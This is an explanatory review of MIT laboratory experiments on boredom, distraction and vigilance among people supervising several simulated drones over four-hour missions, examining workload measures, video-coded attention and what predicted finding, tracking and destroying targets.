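# Boredom and distraction in long laboratory studies of operators supervising several drones

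## Drone supervision with little to do: the concepts

A drone is an uncrewed vehicle, usually an aircraft. A drone supervisor oversees one or more drones while a computer steers them. Because the computer does most of the work, the supervisor may have nothing to do for long stretches. From about 2010 to 2014, researchers, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ran a few experiments on what people do with that time. Volunteers monitored simulated vehicles or industrial plant for three or four hours. The researchers filmed them, noted where their attention went and compared this with how well they did the job.

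*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) describes one such experiment, in which each volunteer supervised several vehicles for four hours. The automation needed the volunteer's input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, or roughly 24, 12 or 8 times per session. It is not obvious that getting bored and looking away between inputs matters, since a supervisor who turns back in time may have lost nothing. To study this question, researchers drew on older work on attention, much of it done with far busier people.

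### Why better automation leaves the operator watching

In supervisory control, a person programs a computer from time to time and continually receives information from it, while the computer runs the vehicle by reading the sensors, working out corrections and moving the controls. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control of Networked Unmanned Vehicles* (Hart, 2010), a master's thesis from MIT, starts from this definition. A pilot who drifts off course corrects the heading by hand, whereas a supervisor leaves the heading to the computer and approves or changes a plan that assigns vehicles to tasks.

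A human operator is still needed because the planning software is brittle. It can consider only the factors its designers could quantify, so the operator has to use judgment when other factors matter. Better software makes this less frequent, which leaves the operator with less to do, but someone still has to monitor the system. Hart cites an older argument, known as the ironies of automation, that the more reliable a system is, the worse people monitor it.

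One person can supervise several drones only because automation does most of the work, so an operator with a whole fleet can still have little to do. Even crews with a single aircraft wait a great deal. MIT News reported in 2012 that operators of the Predator, a missile-carrying US Air Force drone, spent most of their shifts, which lasted up to 12 hours, watching and waiting.

Shorter watches are the natural remedy for boredom, but they require more handovers between crews. In the US Air Force report *Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations*, Thompson, Lopez and colleagues (2006) point out that several military drones have had mishaps during or because of a handover. They also cite a study of air traffic controllers in which nearly half of the errors occurred within 30 minutes of a controller taking over a position. A new operator needs time to learn what is going on, which is a reason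 to change operators less often.

### Task load, workload and boredom

Task load is the amount of work the system requires of the operator. Workload is how busy the operator is or feels. The two usually rise and fall together, but Hart notes that a moderate task load can feel heavy to someone who is easily overwhelmed. An experimenter can set the task load but only measure the workload.

One common measure is utilization, the share of mission time that an operator spends on tasks in the interface. It does not count watching, so an operator who closely watches a quiet map for an hour scores zero. Utilization can also exceed what the mission requires, because an operator with no request to answer can still open windows and rearrange the plan. This excess is called self-imposed utilization. Workload is therefore not necessarily very low in an experiment with a very low task load.

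Hart describes boredom as having a cognitive side, in which the task seems unimportant or too easy, and an emotional side of frustration, dissatisfaction and melancholy. Both describe a state, meaning how someone feels during a particular watch. Boredom proneness is a trait, a lasting tendency to become bored, which psychologists measure by questionnaire. An air force that wanted to use this measure to select patient operators would need it to predict how bored they become on watch.

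Thompson and colleagues measured both trait and state boredom in 28 people who worked on Predator missions. Trait scores correlated at 0.31 with a questionnaire on boredom during the task and at 0.10 with a simple rating of boredom, and neither correlation differed significantly from zero. With so few people, this is only weak evidence that trait and state boredom are unrelated, because the 0.31 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.6. Still, the results mean that a trait score can't be treated as a measure of how bored a person was.

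Hart repeats a figure from the same report, that 92 percent of Predator pilots reported "moderate" to "total" boredom. This was eleven of the twelve pilots in the sample. Among the thirteen sensor operators, who work the aircraft's cameras, eight (62 percent) reported the same. About two-thirds of the whole sample, which also included three intelligence staff, reported at least moderate boredom. The researchers collected the ratings at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada in April and May 2005, from crews flying missions in support of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. The sample was small, but it included a large fraction of all the Air Force's Predator crew members supporting those wars.

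The figure is good evidence that the job bored people, but poor evidence that boredom made them worse at it. More than half the sample had symptoms consistent with a sleep disorder caused by shift work, so the effects of tiredness and boredom are hard to separate. People with higher scores on the task-boredom questionnaire reacted more slowly in a simple test, but the correlation was about the same before the shift (0.43) as after it (0.42). If boring work during the shift had slowed people's reactions, the most bored should have slowed the most, yet boredom had no significant relation to how much a person slowed between the two tests.

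### The vigilance decrement and its rival explanations

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why British airborne radar operators missed German submarines. He had volunteers watch a clock-like hand for two hours and report its rare double jumps. Detections fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more gently after that, according to the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025). Psychologists use the term vigilance decrement for this kind of decline, in which people miss more signals or respond more slowly the longer they keep watch. Group averages show a smooth decline, but individual records seldom follow it closely.

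Two explanations for why attention declines during long monitoring tasks have competed for decades, and Pattyn, Neyt and colleagues (2008) compare them. According to the underload account, a tedious task lowers arousal and attention drifts away from it. Grier (2003) describes this as the traditional view, held by researchers who thought of watching as dull but harmless. According to the resource account, watching is taxing, because looking for rare signals that are hard to tell from the background uses up the limited capacity for sustained mental effort faster than it recovers.

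Both accounts have experimental support. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* lists studies in which harder tasks produced steeper declines, and one in which sleep loss made this worse, consistent with the resource account. It also lists studies in which people did worse on an undemanding task alone than with a second task added, and studies in which more varied or engaging tasks improved performance, consistent with the underload account. The findings may conflict partly because "harder" can mean different things. Making a signal fainter adds strain, whereas adding variety may add interest. Under a compromise theory, mental resources stay constant and the mind wanders by default, but the control that keeps it on the task weakens with time.

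Nobody designed these accounts for a four-hour mission with eight requests, but both have implications for one. If the resource account is right, watching tires the operator. Someone who watches conscientiously should do worse in the fourth hour than in the first, and someone who turns away for ten minutes gets a rest and may respond better afterwards. If the underload account is right, the operator's abilities remain intact but their attention has drifted, probably sooner when requests come every 30 minutes than when they come every 10. Extra work should help, and an alarm that regains the operator's attention should restore most of their performance.

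The underload and resource accounts both predict slower responses late in the mission, so slowing alone cannot show which is right. Distraction is more likely to distinguish them, because it is the failure itself in the underload account but can also help operators recover in the resource account.

A simpler possibility, which Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett suggested in 1963, is that observers decide whether or not to attend to the display. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the research since 1948, revisits their suggestion. Someone who has looked away reports no real signals and raises no false alarms, so their scores are hard to tell apart from those of someone who is still watching but has become both less perceptive and more cautious. Video can partly resolve this, and the MIT researchers used it to sort operators' time into directed, divided and distracted attention, but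 it cannot show whether a person facing the screen is thinking about it.

### The inverted-U curve

Many discussions of workload start from a curve shaped like an upside-down U, in which performance is poor when workload is very low or very high and best somewhere in between. The curve is named after Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, who published in 1908, but their claim was not about workload. Hart describes it as a relation between arousal and performance, and says later writers replaced arousal with workload. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* gives the original variable as stress. Workload differs from arousal, since an operator who has nothing to do but expects an attack at any moment has a low task load and may be highly aroused.

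Drone-control experiments directly support the overloaded end of the curve. Hart cites several in which people who controlled multiple vehicles did significantly worse at a high tempo, and others in which supervisors' performance dropped once utilization passed 70 percent. Hart found no comparable evidence for the underloaded end, and little was known about whether performance also drops steeply when one person supervises several highly automated vehicles with hardly anything to do. One practical obstacle is that an underload experiment has to keep each volunteer in the room for hours, while an overload experiment can produce plenty of data in a short session.

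Evidence from neighboring fields is inconclusive. Hart mentions a study of American air traffic controllers in which a high percentage of errors from poor planning or lapses of attention occurred when traffic was simple. This seems to fit the left side of the curve, but if controllers spend most of their time with simple traffic, many of their errors will occur then anyway. In a 2022 laboratory study, performance declined over time under low and high mental load but held steady under moderate load, a result that later work did not always reproduce.

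Critics whom Hart cites also say the curve predicts poorly. It doesn't specify where the middle lies, so researchers can attribute a drop in performance to either underload or overload after the fact. An experiment that compares several low task loads is narrower and more useful because it tests whether people do worse as the demands on them shrink further.

### What classic vigilance tests leave out

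Classic vigilance tests, though quiet, are much busier than a drone mission. *The vigilance decrement* reproduces performance curves from three laboratories, each with about 30 signals an hour and watches of at most two hours. In other tests, something appeared every few seconds and the observer had to judge whether it was a signal. One sonar study that Hart describes played ten target tones a minute for 28 minutes. By contrast, Mastracchio and colleagues' volunteers had to give input only two to six times an hour. A person in a classic test is constantly reminded of the task, and the session ends by what would be the midpoint of a four-hour mission.

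The tests also remove nearly everything else a person could attend to, so they cannot show whether interruptions of the kind found in real work cause lapses or prevent them. Mackworth found that a telephone call or a half-hour break reduced or abolished the decline, whereas urging people to pay special attention had no effect. Real operators also interrupt themselves. Hart quotes a Predator pilot who was likely to follow the chatter in commanders' chat rooms and who spoke of eating sweets and crisps during hours of watching a house.

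Hancock (2013), in *In Search of Vigilance*, goes further and asks whether laboratories partly create the vigilance decrement by forcing people to keep watch. In response, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites similar declines in automated driving and military monitoring. It also reports a study of mammogram reading, a high-stakes task, in which people's ability to detect the critical signs did not fall with time. Thompson and colleagues cite a 1998 simulation study of Army drone operators in which night work impaired target detection and slowed reactions on 8- to 10-hour flights but not on 3-hour flights.

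A laboratory study that reproduces the long idle periods of real missions yields little data. A volunteer who receives eight requests in four hours supplies only eight response times, so one badly timed glance away can shift that person's average a good deal.

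## The first four-hour experiment and how its operators spent their time

Hart's thesis and the 2013 paper by Mastracchio and colleagues describe the same four-hour experiment, in which requests arrived every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Each volunteer supervised four simulated vehicles and could do almost anything between requests. Hart expected volunteers with fewer requests to be less busy, and wanted to know whether they would also perform worse.

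### Three operators to a room

Thirty-nine people took part, in thirteen groups of three. Each group shared a mock control room, but every volunteer ran a separate mission and had no reason to cooperate with the others. Testing three people at once saved time. It also gave them someone to talk to, which Hart considered realistic because drone crews usually share a room with colleagues doing other jobs.

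Each workstation had two screens. The left one showed the mission, and volunteers could use the right one for anything, including the internet. They could also read magazines or books, use their phones, eat and chat. The researchers stayed next door and came in four times to check on them. When someone went to the restroom, a researcher paused that person's simulation.

Each volunteer received $125, and the best performer won a $250 gift card for an electronics store. The volunteers knew a camera was filming them and had read in the consent form that the study was about long missions with little work.

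To make the mission quiet, Hart slowed down a simulation that the laboratory had used for ten-minute tests with much busier operators. The vehicles moved at a tenth of their earlier speed and took almost an hour to cross the map. There were only four targets to find, at most two of them hostile. The software "uncloaked" one at the start of each hour, and no vehicle could detect it before then. The volunteers didn't know this, so they could not tell an empty area from one where a target had yet to appear.

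### The operator's tasks in OPS-USERS

The simulation is called OPS-USERS, short for Onboard Planning System for Unmanned Vehicles Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance. One person oversees a boat that keeps to a river, two aircraft that search for targets and follow them, and an armed helicopter that destroys hostile targets. The operator adds jobs to a list, and planning software divides them among the vehicles. The operator doesn't steer the vehicles and can't assign a job to a particular one.

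The vehicles search the map on their own, but the operator can right-click on a place to add a search task there, with a priority and a time window. The operator's input helps, and Hart cites earlier work in which a person and the software together covered the map more completely than the software did alone.

When a vehicle finds a target, a window opens. The operator drags the view until a symbol appears, labels the target hostile, unknown or friendly, and gives it a priority. The symbols stand in for camera images, so operators don't have to interpret blurry pictures. The vehicles then keep returning to hostile and unknown targets to follow their movements. A target counts as lost if a vehicle can't find it at its last known position or at the position predicted from its last speed and direction. Tracking is almost entirely automatic, and operators lost about one target each on average.

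Once the armed helicopter sights a hostile target, another window opens. The operator has to find the target in it and click a button to approve the missile launch.

A simulated command center also sends the operator text messages containing new information about which targets matter most, requests to search a particular place, or questions, such as how many targets the operator has found. Each message comes with a tone, and the message box blinks until the operator clicks on it.

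Hart varied the replanning task. At the end of each replan interval, a button blinks, and clicking it opens a screen that compares three schedules: the current one, the software's new proposal, and a working version that the operator can change. The operator can drag an unassigned task into the middle of the screen to see whether the vehicles have time for it. Sometimes the vehicles can fit it in only by dropping another task, which then pops back out. The vehicles don't start new tasks until the operator accepts a schedule. Operators can also open this screen without waiting for a request, and the volunteers did so constantly.

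### Why all three groups were equally busy

Hart aimed for a utilization of 15 percent in the group with the most requests and 5 percent in the group with the fewest. To see how actual utilization differed from these targets, Hart separated required utilization from self-imposed utilization. Required utilization is the time operators spent doing reviews that the software requested and searches that the command center requested, identifying new targets, and approving launches.

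| Replan interval | Requests in four hours | Utilization Hart aimed for | Required utilization | Required work in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | about 24 | 15% | 2.4% | 5.8 |
| 20 minutes | about 12 | 10% | 1.7% | 4.1 |
| 30 minutes | about 8 | 5% | 1.6% | 3.8 |

The mission required far less work than Hart had planned. Across all volunteers, required utilization averaged 1.9 percent, or about four and a half minutes in four hours. The three groups differed significantly on this measure, but the largest gap between them was two minutes. The group with the most requests received about 16 more than the group with the fewest, and each extra request seems to have taken only seven or eight seconds.

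Total utilization averaged 11.4 percent, or about 27 minutes, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points. Operators gave themselves about 23 minutes of extra work, so the difference of 16 requests between groups had little effect on the total. The average operator replanned about 190 times without a request, about once every 75 seconds, and created about 180 search tasks that the command center had not asked for. The least active operator replanned 46 times unprompted, almost twice as often as the software prompted operators in the busiest group.

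Total utilization did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.94). With about ten people in each group, the test could easily have missed a gap of two percentage points, but it would almost certainly have detected the ten-point gap Hart had planned.

Hart concludes that people are uncomfortable with very little work and "crave at least a moderate level of workload". Some of the evidence supports this. A vehicle covered only about 2 percent of the distance across the map in 75 seconds, so there can't often have been much to replan. In the earlier ten-minute study, people who received few replanning requests from the software replanned more often than requested.

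But some of the self-imposed work was probably an attempt to win a contest with a $250 prize. Finding targets quickly improved the score, and creating search tasks was the operator's main way to influence how quickly the vehicles found them. Because the remaining targets were not yet detectable, an operator who had searched everywhere had a good reason to start again. Each new search task also needed a new schedule before any vehicle would act on it, which probably explains why people who created many extra search tasks also did a lot of extra replanning (the correlation was 0.91). The experiment can't separate attempts to win from attempts to escape boredom, because both involved the same clicks.

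People with higher total utilization answered the command center's questions less accurately, with a correlation of -0.50, so the extra activity may also have reduced their accuracy.

MIT News reported that the simulation required human input 5 percent of the time, while most people kept busy for 11 percent. The 5 percent matches Hart's target for the least busy group, but Hart measured 1.9 percent. By that measurement, operators were busy for about six times as long as the mission required, rather than twice as long.

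Because all three groups were equally busy, the experiment could not compare different workloads as intended. Hart acknowledges in the results chapter that the design neither confirmed nor ruled out the low end of the inverted-U curve. The thesis nevertheless concludes that the curve does not hold for low workload, which is a stronger claim than the results support. The experiment is more useful as a record of how 30 people spent four hours with little to do.

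### How researchers coded attention from video

Researchers watched each recording and made a time-stamped note whenever the volunteer started doing something new. They assigned each activity to one of three attention states and counted the time until the next note toward that state.

In directed attention, the volunteer appears focused and only watches or uses the interface. In divided attention, the volunteer looks at the interface while also doing something else, such as eating, yawning, stretching, talking, or playing Minesweeper on the same screen. In distracted attention, the volunteer pays no attention to the interface, for example while sleeping, reading a book, checking a phone, browsing on the second screen, or talking with their back to the computer.

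As a check, three raters coded 5 of the 30 videos. Hart reports that they agreed completely and credits the clear rules. Perfect agreement is surprising for four-hour recordings of people who kept shifting, snacking and glancing around. Hart doesn't explain what the raters had to agree on or say whether they worked independently. Agreement would be fairly easy if somebody had already marked each activity and the raters only had to choose its category, but perfect agreement would be extraordinary if they also had to find the moment of every change.

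A single camera filmed all three volunteers in the room. Hart lists this as one of the experiment's sources of error and notes that a close view of each person's face and of whatever they were looking at could have made the coding more accurate. Agreement among the three raters does not rule out error, because raters who watch the same unclear footage are likely to make the same mistakes.

A more basic problem is that the categories don't quite match attention. An operator who stares at the map while thinking about dinner counts as directed, so the directed share overstates how long operators were thinking about the mission.

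The rules can also undercount directed attention. A volunteer who yawns or scratches while watching the map is counted as having divided attention, although these actions barely interfere with watching. Such physical activities, including snacking and shifting in the seat, took up 17 percent of the session on average, out of 22 percent for all divided attention. Talking and playing games while watching took up only about 4 percent. If the physical activities counted as directed attention, its share would rise from 34 to about 51 percent. The rules are also inconsistent about glances at a neighbor, which count as divided attention even though the volunteer is looking away from the screen.

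The simplest distinction, whether an operator was facing the mission screen, is therefore the most dependable, but even this depends on the researchers' rule. In a later experiment at the same laboratory, reported in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues used a separate camera for each operator. They counted operators as distracted only if they were not in a position to see the interface, for example because they had turned around or were working on a laptop. Hart's rule counted someone browsing on the screen next to the mission as distracted, but this one might not, so the two experiments' figures for distraction may not be directly comparable.

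### Where the time went

On average, volunteers faced the mission screen for 56 percent of the session and were distracted for 44 percent.

| Attention state | Average share | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest | Average in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | 34% | 15 points | 10% and 75% | 82 |
| Divided | 22% | 13 points | 9% and 55% | 53 |
| Distracted | 44% | 20 points | 7% and 79% | 106 |

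The volunteers varied widely around the averages. The least distracted looked away for about 17 minutes in total, and the most distracted for more than three hours.

Operators were distracted 44 percent of the time, which is not the majority that Hart reports. It is also not certain that people in general would spend more time distracted than directed, because that difference had a p value of 0.098 and Hart's threshold, adjusted for multiple comparisons, was 0.026. Divided attention was clearly the least common state, and it would have been rarer still if yawns and stretches had not counted towards it.

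Volunteers spent most of their distracted time on phones, homework, email, websites and books, which took up 29 percent of the average session, or about 70 minutes. Every volunteer spent at least 4 percent of the session this way. Conversations away from the screen took up another 9 percent on average, although some people had none and one spent 29 percent of the session on them. Sleeping, meals and other physical distractions took up 6 percent. One volunteer slept for nearly half an hour, and in another room a political argument lasted about two hours.

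Together with utilization, these figures imply that operators in a typical session worked in the interface for about 27 minutes, watched the screen without doing anything for about 107 and looked elsewhere for about 106. This assumes that they faced the screen whenever they were working. Operators therefore still spent much of the session watching, even though they were free to do other things.

Hart attributes the distraction to boredom and mentions the volunteers' comments and their "pained looks" on video. This is plausible, but the volunteers did not fill in a boredom questionnaire. The survey afterward asked how confident, busy and distracted they had felt and how well they thought they had done. Only two said they had felt busy, and everyone else chose "not busy" or "idle", so the workload felt low to most of them despite the extra work. Without a measure of boredom, there is no way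 to tell volunteers who found the mission unbearable from those who had homework to finish and trusted the software.

Hart supplied a spare screen with internet access and told people they could use it, which must have increased distraction. The camera and the gift card prize probably reduced it. Hart was surprised by how much directed attention people maintained, and thought the gift card was the reason. An air force that banned phones or offered no reward for doing well might see quite different figures.

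### Attention hour by hour

Directed attention was highest in the first hour. It fell by 13 percentage points in the second and by another 7 in the third, then rose by 2 in the fourth, a change small enough to be due to chance. These differences and the overall average of 34 percent imply hourly shares of roughly 46, 34, 27 and 29 percent.

About two-thirds of the decline happened between the first hour and the second, although Hart concludes that it came mainly in the second half of the mission. The drop from the first hour also has the strongest statistical support. The further drop between the second and third hours is less certain because its p value of 0.008 was not adjusted for the six comparisons Hart made.

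Hart calls this decline in directed attention a loss of vigilance, but the study measured how operators appeared on video, not how well they detected or responded to events. Some of the decline may come from operators who were still watching but yawned and fidgeted more as they tired, because yawning counted as divided attention. Hart's hourly analysis covers only directed attention, so it can't separate time lost to phones from time lost to stretching.

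The timing also doesn't show why attention fell, because both the underload and the resource account allow for an early decline. People may also have learned how little watching the mission needed. Mkrtchyan and colleagues tested volunteers in two sessions, and several said that after the first they could monitor the system less and still feel satisfied with how the mission was going. This would explain why attention fell quickly and then leveled off, since most of the learning would happen in the first hour or two. The leveling off is harder to explain if watching wears people down steadily, although operators who spent much of the third hour looking elsewhere may have been recovering.

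Thirty minutes before the end of the session, the part of the display that showed upcoming events turned gray, so operators could tell that the session was almost over. This may have led some of them to make a final effort and others to stop trying.

### Did reactions get faster or slower?

Mastracchio and colleagues also report in their abstract that reaction times to events generated by the system "generally decreased" over the four hours, as did people's ability to maintain directed attention. Taken literally, this means people responded faster as their attention declined. But because the sentence groups reaction times with a loss of attention, the researchers may have meant that reactions became slower.

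If people slowed down, the result was an ordinary vigilance decrement. If they sped up, growing inattention did not slow them overall, perhaps because practice made up for it. This is plausible because the volunteers had trained mostly on the fast version of the simulation and had practiced for only about ten minutes just before the session.

Hart's thesis can't settle the question because it gives reaction times only as averages for the whole session. Operators took an average of 8.6 seconds to click the blinking replan button (individual averages ranged from 1.7 to 27 seconds), 19 seconds to answer a question from the command center (3 to 48), and 21 seconds to create a search task the center had requested (10 to 30).

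Operators answered replan requests in 8.6 seconds on average, which is short for people who were distracted for almost half the session. Hart describes a tone for chat messages but only a blinking button for replan requests. Someone absorbed in a book for ten minutes could leave the button blinking for a long time, and a few such delays would raise the average considerably. Many people must therefore have looked back at the screen often, which fits with how frequently they replanned on their own initiative. However, Hart doesn't report how many requests people ignored altogether, and an average of the requests they answered would leave those out.

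Any hourly trend in these reactions would also rest on very little data, about two clicks an hour for an operator with a 30-minute replan interval.

In Hart's session averages, people with higher required utilization were slower to answer questions (a correlation of 0.50) and to create requested search tasks (0.44). Hart explains this with malleable attentional resources theory, which holds that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when there is little to do. But on that theory, people with less required work should have been slower, not faster.

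A simpler explanation is that slow people had higher required utilization because they were slow. The measure includes the time a person spends on each required task, including reading and answering messages. Someone who takes 40 seconds to answer a question therefore has both a longer reaction time and a higher required utilization than someone who takes 10 seconds, even if both receive the same questions.

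### The people and the missing data

The volunteers were 19 to 32 years old, with an average age of 23, which Hart describes as typical of military drone operators. Forty-three percent had military experience, but the background survey did not ask about experience with drones, and Hart does not identify any of the volunteers as a working drone operator. Sixteen of the 39 had taken part in the earlier ten-minute study, and the others received about an hour and a half of equivalent training, so all of them were new to long missions in this simulation. Professionals used to long, quiet shifts might spend their time differently and, unlike the volunteers, would face consequences for missing a target.

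Software failures left Hart with complete data for only 30 people, 19 men and 11 women, and some measures are available for just 27 or 28 of them. If the failures were random, they only made the sample smaller. But constant replanning may have put more strain on the software, in which case the busiest operators would be the most likely to be missing. Each failure also interrupted the test session. This may have given the others in the room a break, and breaks can restore attention.

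Hart notes that the missions also differed slightly, because the hidden targets' movements were not controlled well enough to give everyone the same number of hostile targets at the same times. This matters little for how people spent their time, but it adds chance differences to their scores.

Finally, people who shared a room influenced each other. The political argument distracted at least two people at once, and when one of them turned back to his mission, the other tended to look away too, usually at a project on her laptop. Other rooms stayed silent. Hart's statistical tests still treat the 30 people as independent. If differences between rooms caused a third of the variation in distraction, the 30 people would provide only about as much information about distraction as 20 people tested alone.

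The hourly decline in directed attention is large and compares each person with themselves, so it would probably remain after a correction for this. Comparisons between people are less robust. For example, directed attention correlated with total utilization at 0.43 (p = 0.017), and a smaller effective sample could easily make that correlation nonsignificant.

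## What predicted targets found, tracked and destroyed

The three groups in the four-hour experiment turned out to be equally busy, so Hart could learn little about workload and performance by comparing them. Hart instead looked for differences between individual operators that were associated with good or bad performance. The main candidates were utilization, directed attention and video game experience.

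### The three scores

The finding score is based on the time the operator took to find each target, divided by the time the target was available. A target that the software uncloaked at the start of the second hour was available for 180 minutes, so an operator who found it after 45 minutes has a ratio of 0.25. The destruction score uses the same kind of ratio for the time taken to destroy hostile targets. Lower scores are better. The worst possible finding score is 4, for an operator who finds nothing, and the worst possible destruction score is 2, for one who destroys nothing.

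Hart defines the two scores as averages over the targets that an operator found or destroyed. The software can't have calculated exactly this. An average of such ratios never exceeds 1, yet the thesis gives possible ranges of 0 to 4 and 0 to 2, and one operator had a finding score of 1.3. The numbers fit if the software counted every missed target as 1, added the ratios, and divided by the number of targets the operator found or destroyed. Someone who found one target of four at the last moment would then get (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 1 = 4, the same as someone who found none.

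The two versions treat missed targets very differently. Suppose there are two hostile targets, and an operator who destroys both has ratios of 0.2 and 0.3.

| Result | Destruction score as defined | Destruction score if a miss counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys both | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Destroys only the first | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Destroys neither | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Under the printed definition, an operator who misses the second target scores better than one who destroys both, but the score jumps to 2 for an operator who misses both. In the other version, each miss worsens the score by about a point. That version also fits Hart's remark that the destruction results fell into three separate clusters.

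The tracking score is the share of time that the vehicles kept track of a target between its discovery and the end of the session, averaged over the targets found. It averaged 97 percent and was never below 80 percent. Failing to find a target does not lower the score, unless the operator finds none and gets zero.

Hart calculated an overall score by adding the finding score to twice the destruction score, leaving out tracking because it was mostly automatic. The doubling was meant to put both scores on a scale from 0 to 4. But finding scores varied little (a standard deviation of 0.28) and destruction scores varied a lot (0.69), so after the doubling, destruction scores varied about five times as much as finding scores. The overall score must therefore have a correlation of at least 0.98 with the destruction score alone, which means it reflects little more than whether and when an operator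 destroyed one or two targets.

### What went with better scores

Hart fitted a regression to each of the three scores using backward selection, which starts with all the candidate predictors and repeatedly removes the least useful one until only useful ones remain. The candidates were utilization (u), directed attention (d), divided attention and gaming level (g). Utilization and attention are fractions, so 11.4 percent is 0.114. Gaming level is 1 for non-gamers and 2 for gamers.

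| Score | Regression | R² | p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding (lower is better) | 0.906 − 4.282u | 0.254 | u: 0.007 |
| Tracking (higher is better) | 0.998 − 0.637u + 0.131d | 0.189 | u: 0.048; d: 0.049 |
| Destruction (lower is better) | 1.177 − 9.055u + 0.518g | 0.326 | u: 0.015; g: 0.038 |

The predictors accounted for a third or less of the variation between operators in every score, as measured by R².

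To see how large the effects are, compare an operator with average utilization and a busier one, both with average directed attention.

| | Average operator | Busier operator |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 11.4% (27 minutes) | 16% (38 minutes) |
| Directed attention | 34% | 34% |
| Predicted finding score | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Predicted tracking score | 97.0% | 94.1% |
| Predicted destruction score, non-gamer | 0.66 | 0.25 |
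| Predicted destruction score, gamer | 1.18 | 0.76 |

If both operators found all four targets, the busier one would find them about half an hour sooner on average, a large gain for 11 extra minutes of work. However, the busier operator would track targets for three percentage points less of the time, or about three and a half minutes less over two hours of following a target.

Directed attention and utilization were about equally important for tracking when compared by standard deviation. An increase of one standard deviation in directed attention (15 points) went with a gain of 2.0 points in tracking, and an increase of one standard deviation in utilization (3.4 points) went with a loss of 2.1. Hart notes that directed attention helped tracking only about a fifth as much as utilization hurt it. That ratio is correct per percentage point, but operators differed far more in directed attention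 than in utilization.

### Why extra interaction could help search and attack

The earlier ten-minute study by Cummings, How and colleagues, *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, helps explain the search result. Each vehicle looked for the path most likely to reveal a new target, but it planned only four waypoints ahead because the calculation grows exponentially with path length. A vehicle could therefore keep searching nearby and neglect a distant part of the map. An operator who noticed the gap could add a search task there.

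Thirty-one volunteers each flew three ten-minute missions, in which the software prompted them to review a new schedule every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. To find out what the human contributed, Cummings and colleagues compared the missions of nine volunteers with 27 missions by a single "obedient" operator, who accepted every proposed schedule at once and never added a search task. The nine volunteers found up to 50 percent more targets than the obedient operator, and at least 20 percent more at every prompting rate. The comparison favors human guidance, because these nine had followed the prompts and performed better than the other volunteers. It still supports the idea that operators find more targets when they direct the search.

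Guidance made no difference to the number of hostile targets destroyed (p = 0.974), whereas in Hart's regression busier operators did better at destruction. Differences in how long targets waited may explain this, because the vehicles cannot begin an attack until the operator accepts a schedule that includes it. The obedient operator accepted a new schedule at least every two minutes. In the four-hour mission, an operator who waited for the software's next request could leave a newly found hostile target alone for up to half an hour, while one who replanned every minute or so would avoid that delay. Consistent with this, people who did more unprompted replanning had better destruction scores (a correlation of -0.43, p = 0.025, where a negative correlation means better performance).

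Finding targets early also helped operators destroy them, since the helicopter can't attack a target that is still hidden. The finding and destruction scores correlated at 0.59, so busier operators may have scored better on destruction partly because they found targets earlier.

### Why it could hurt tracking

The planner schedules return visits to each target according to how fast the target's position is becoming uncertain, which no person could calculate as quickly. Hart suggests that operators who intervened a lot delayed these assignments. An added search task can also send a vehicle away from a target it would otherwise have revisited.

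*Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Maere, Clare and Cummings) reports the same trade-off from an experiment in which operators could change how often the software prompted them. The more the operators replanned, the more targets the vehicles destroyed, but the worse the vehicles tracked the others.

Another possible reason is that busier operators found targets sooner, so their vehicles had more targets to follow, and for longer. An operator who found one target near the end of the session left the vehicles little time to lose it. The tracking regression doesn't account for how many targets each person found or when, so it cannot separate the effect of this larger tracking load from the harm done by interference.

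According to Hart, directed attention may have helped because an operator watching the map could see that a target was about to be lost and send a vehicle to look for it. In the ten-minute missions, where the software kept track of targets 79 to 99 percent of the time, Cummings and colleagues could not detect any human contribution to tracking.

### How strong the evidence is

The regressions for targets found and destroyed used data from 27 people, and the regression for targets tracked used data from 28. People who shared a room also influenced each other. Backward selection makes the final p-values look more convincing than they are, because they are calculated as if the remaining predictors had been the only candidates from the start.

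The link between utilization and targets found is the best supported. Its p-value stayed below 0.01 at every stage of the selection procedure, and the size of the effect barely changed. The result for targets destroyed is less certain. With all four candidate predictors included, utilization had a p-value of 0.054 and gaming 0.076, and both fell below 0.05 only after the procedure had removed the two attention measures.

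Tracking has the weakest support. Both of its p-values are just under 0.05, and a test of the whole regression, calculated from its R² and the number of operators, gives a p-value of about 0.07. Most tracking scores were also close to the maximum of 100 percent, and in Hart's checks they failed the tests for a normal distribution and equal variance. This matters because tracking is the only one of the three scores for which directed attention remained a predictor.

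Besides its regressions, the thesis reports many correlations among twelve performance measures, three kinds of utilization and three attention states, which make 153 possible pairs. If none of the pairs were truly related, about eight would still have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. A likely example is that operators with better destruction scores were slower (p = 0.046) and less accurate (p = 0.035) when the command center asked them to create a search task. Hart suggests that they were too focused on destroying a target to attend to the request. Chance is at least as good an explanation, because operators had at most two targets to destroy in four hours and so had none to focus on for most of the session.

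Even the solid link between utilization and finding targets may not mean that staying busy improved the search. Finding a target creates work, which raises utilization, but required work took up too little of the session to explain much of the link. A more serious possibility is that keen or skillful operators both clicked more and chose better places to search. Telling these explanations apart would have required randomly assigning some operators to add searches regularly and others to leave the vehicles alone.

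### Directed attention and missed targets

Operators with more directed attention tended to score better overall, with a rank correlation of 0.372 (p = 0.056). Hart calls this marginally significant and treats it as an important finding. With 27 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.66.

It is also unclear whether watching the screen itself helped operators destroy targets. People with more directed attention also had higher utilization, and when the destruction regression included both, directed attention added almost nothing (p = 0.75). Perhaps watching helped mainly because operators who faced the screen also did more.

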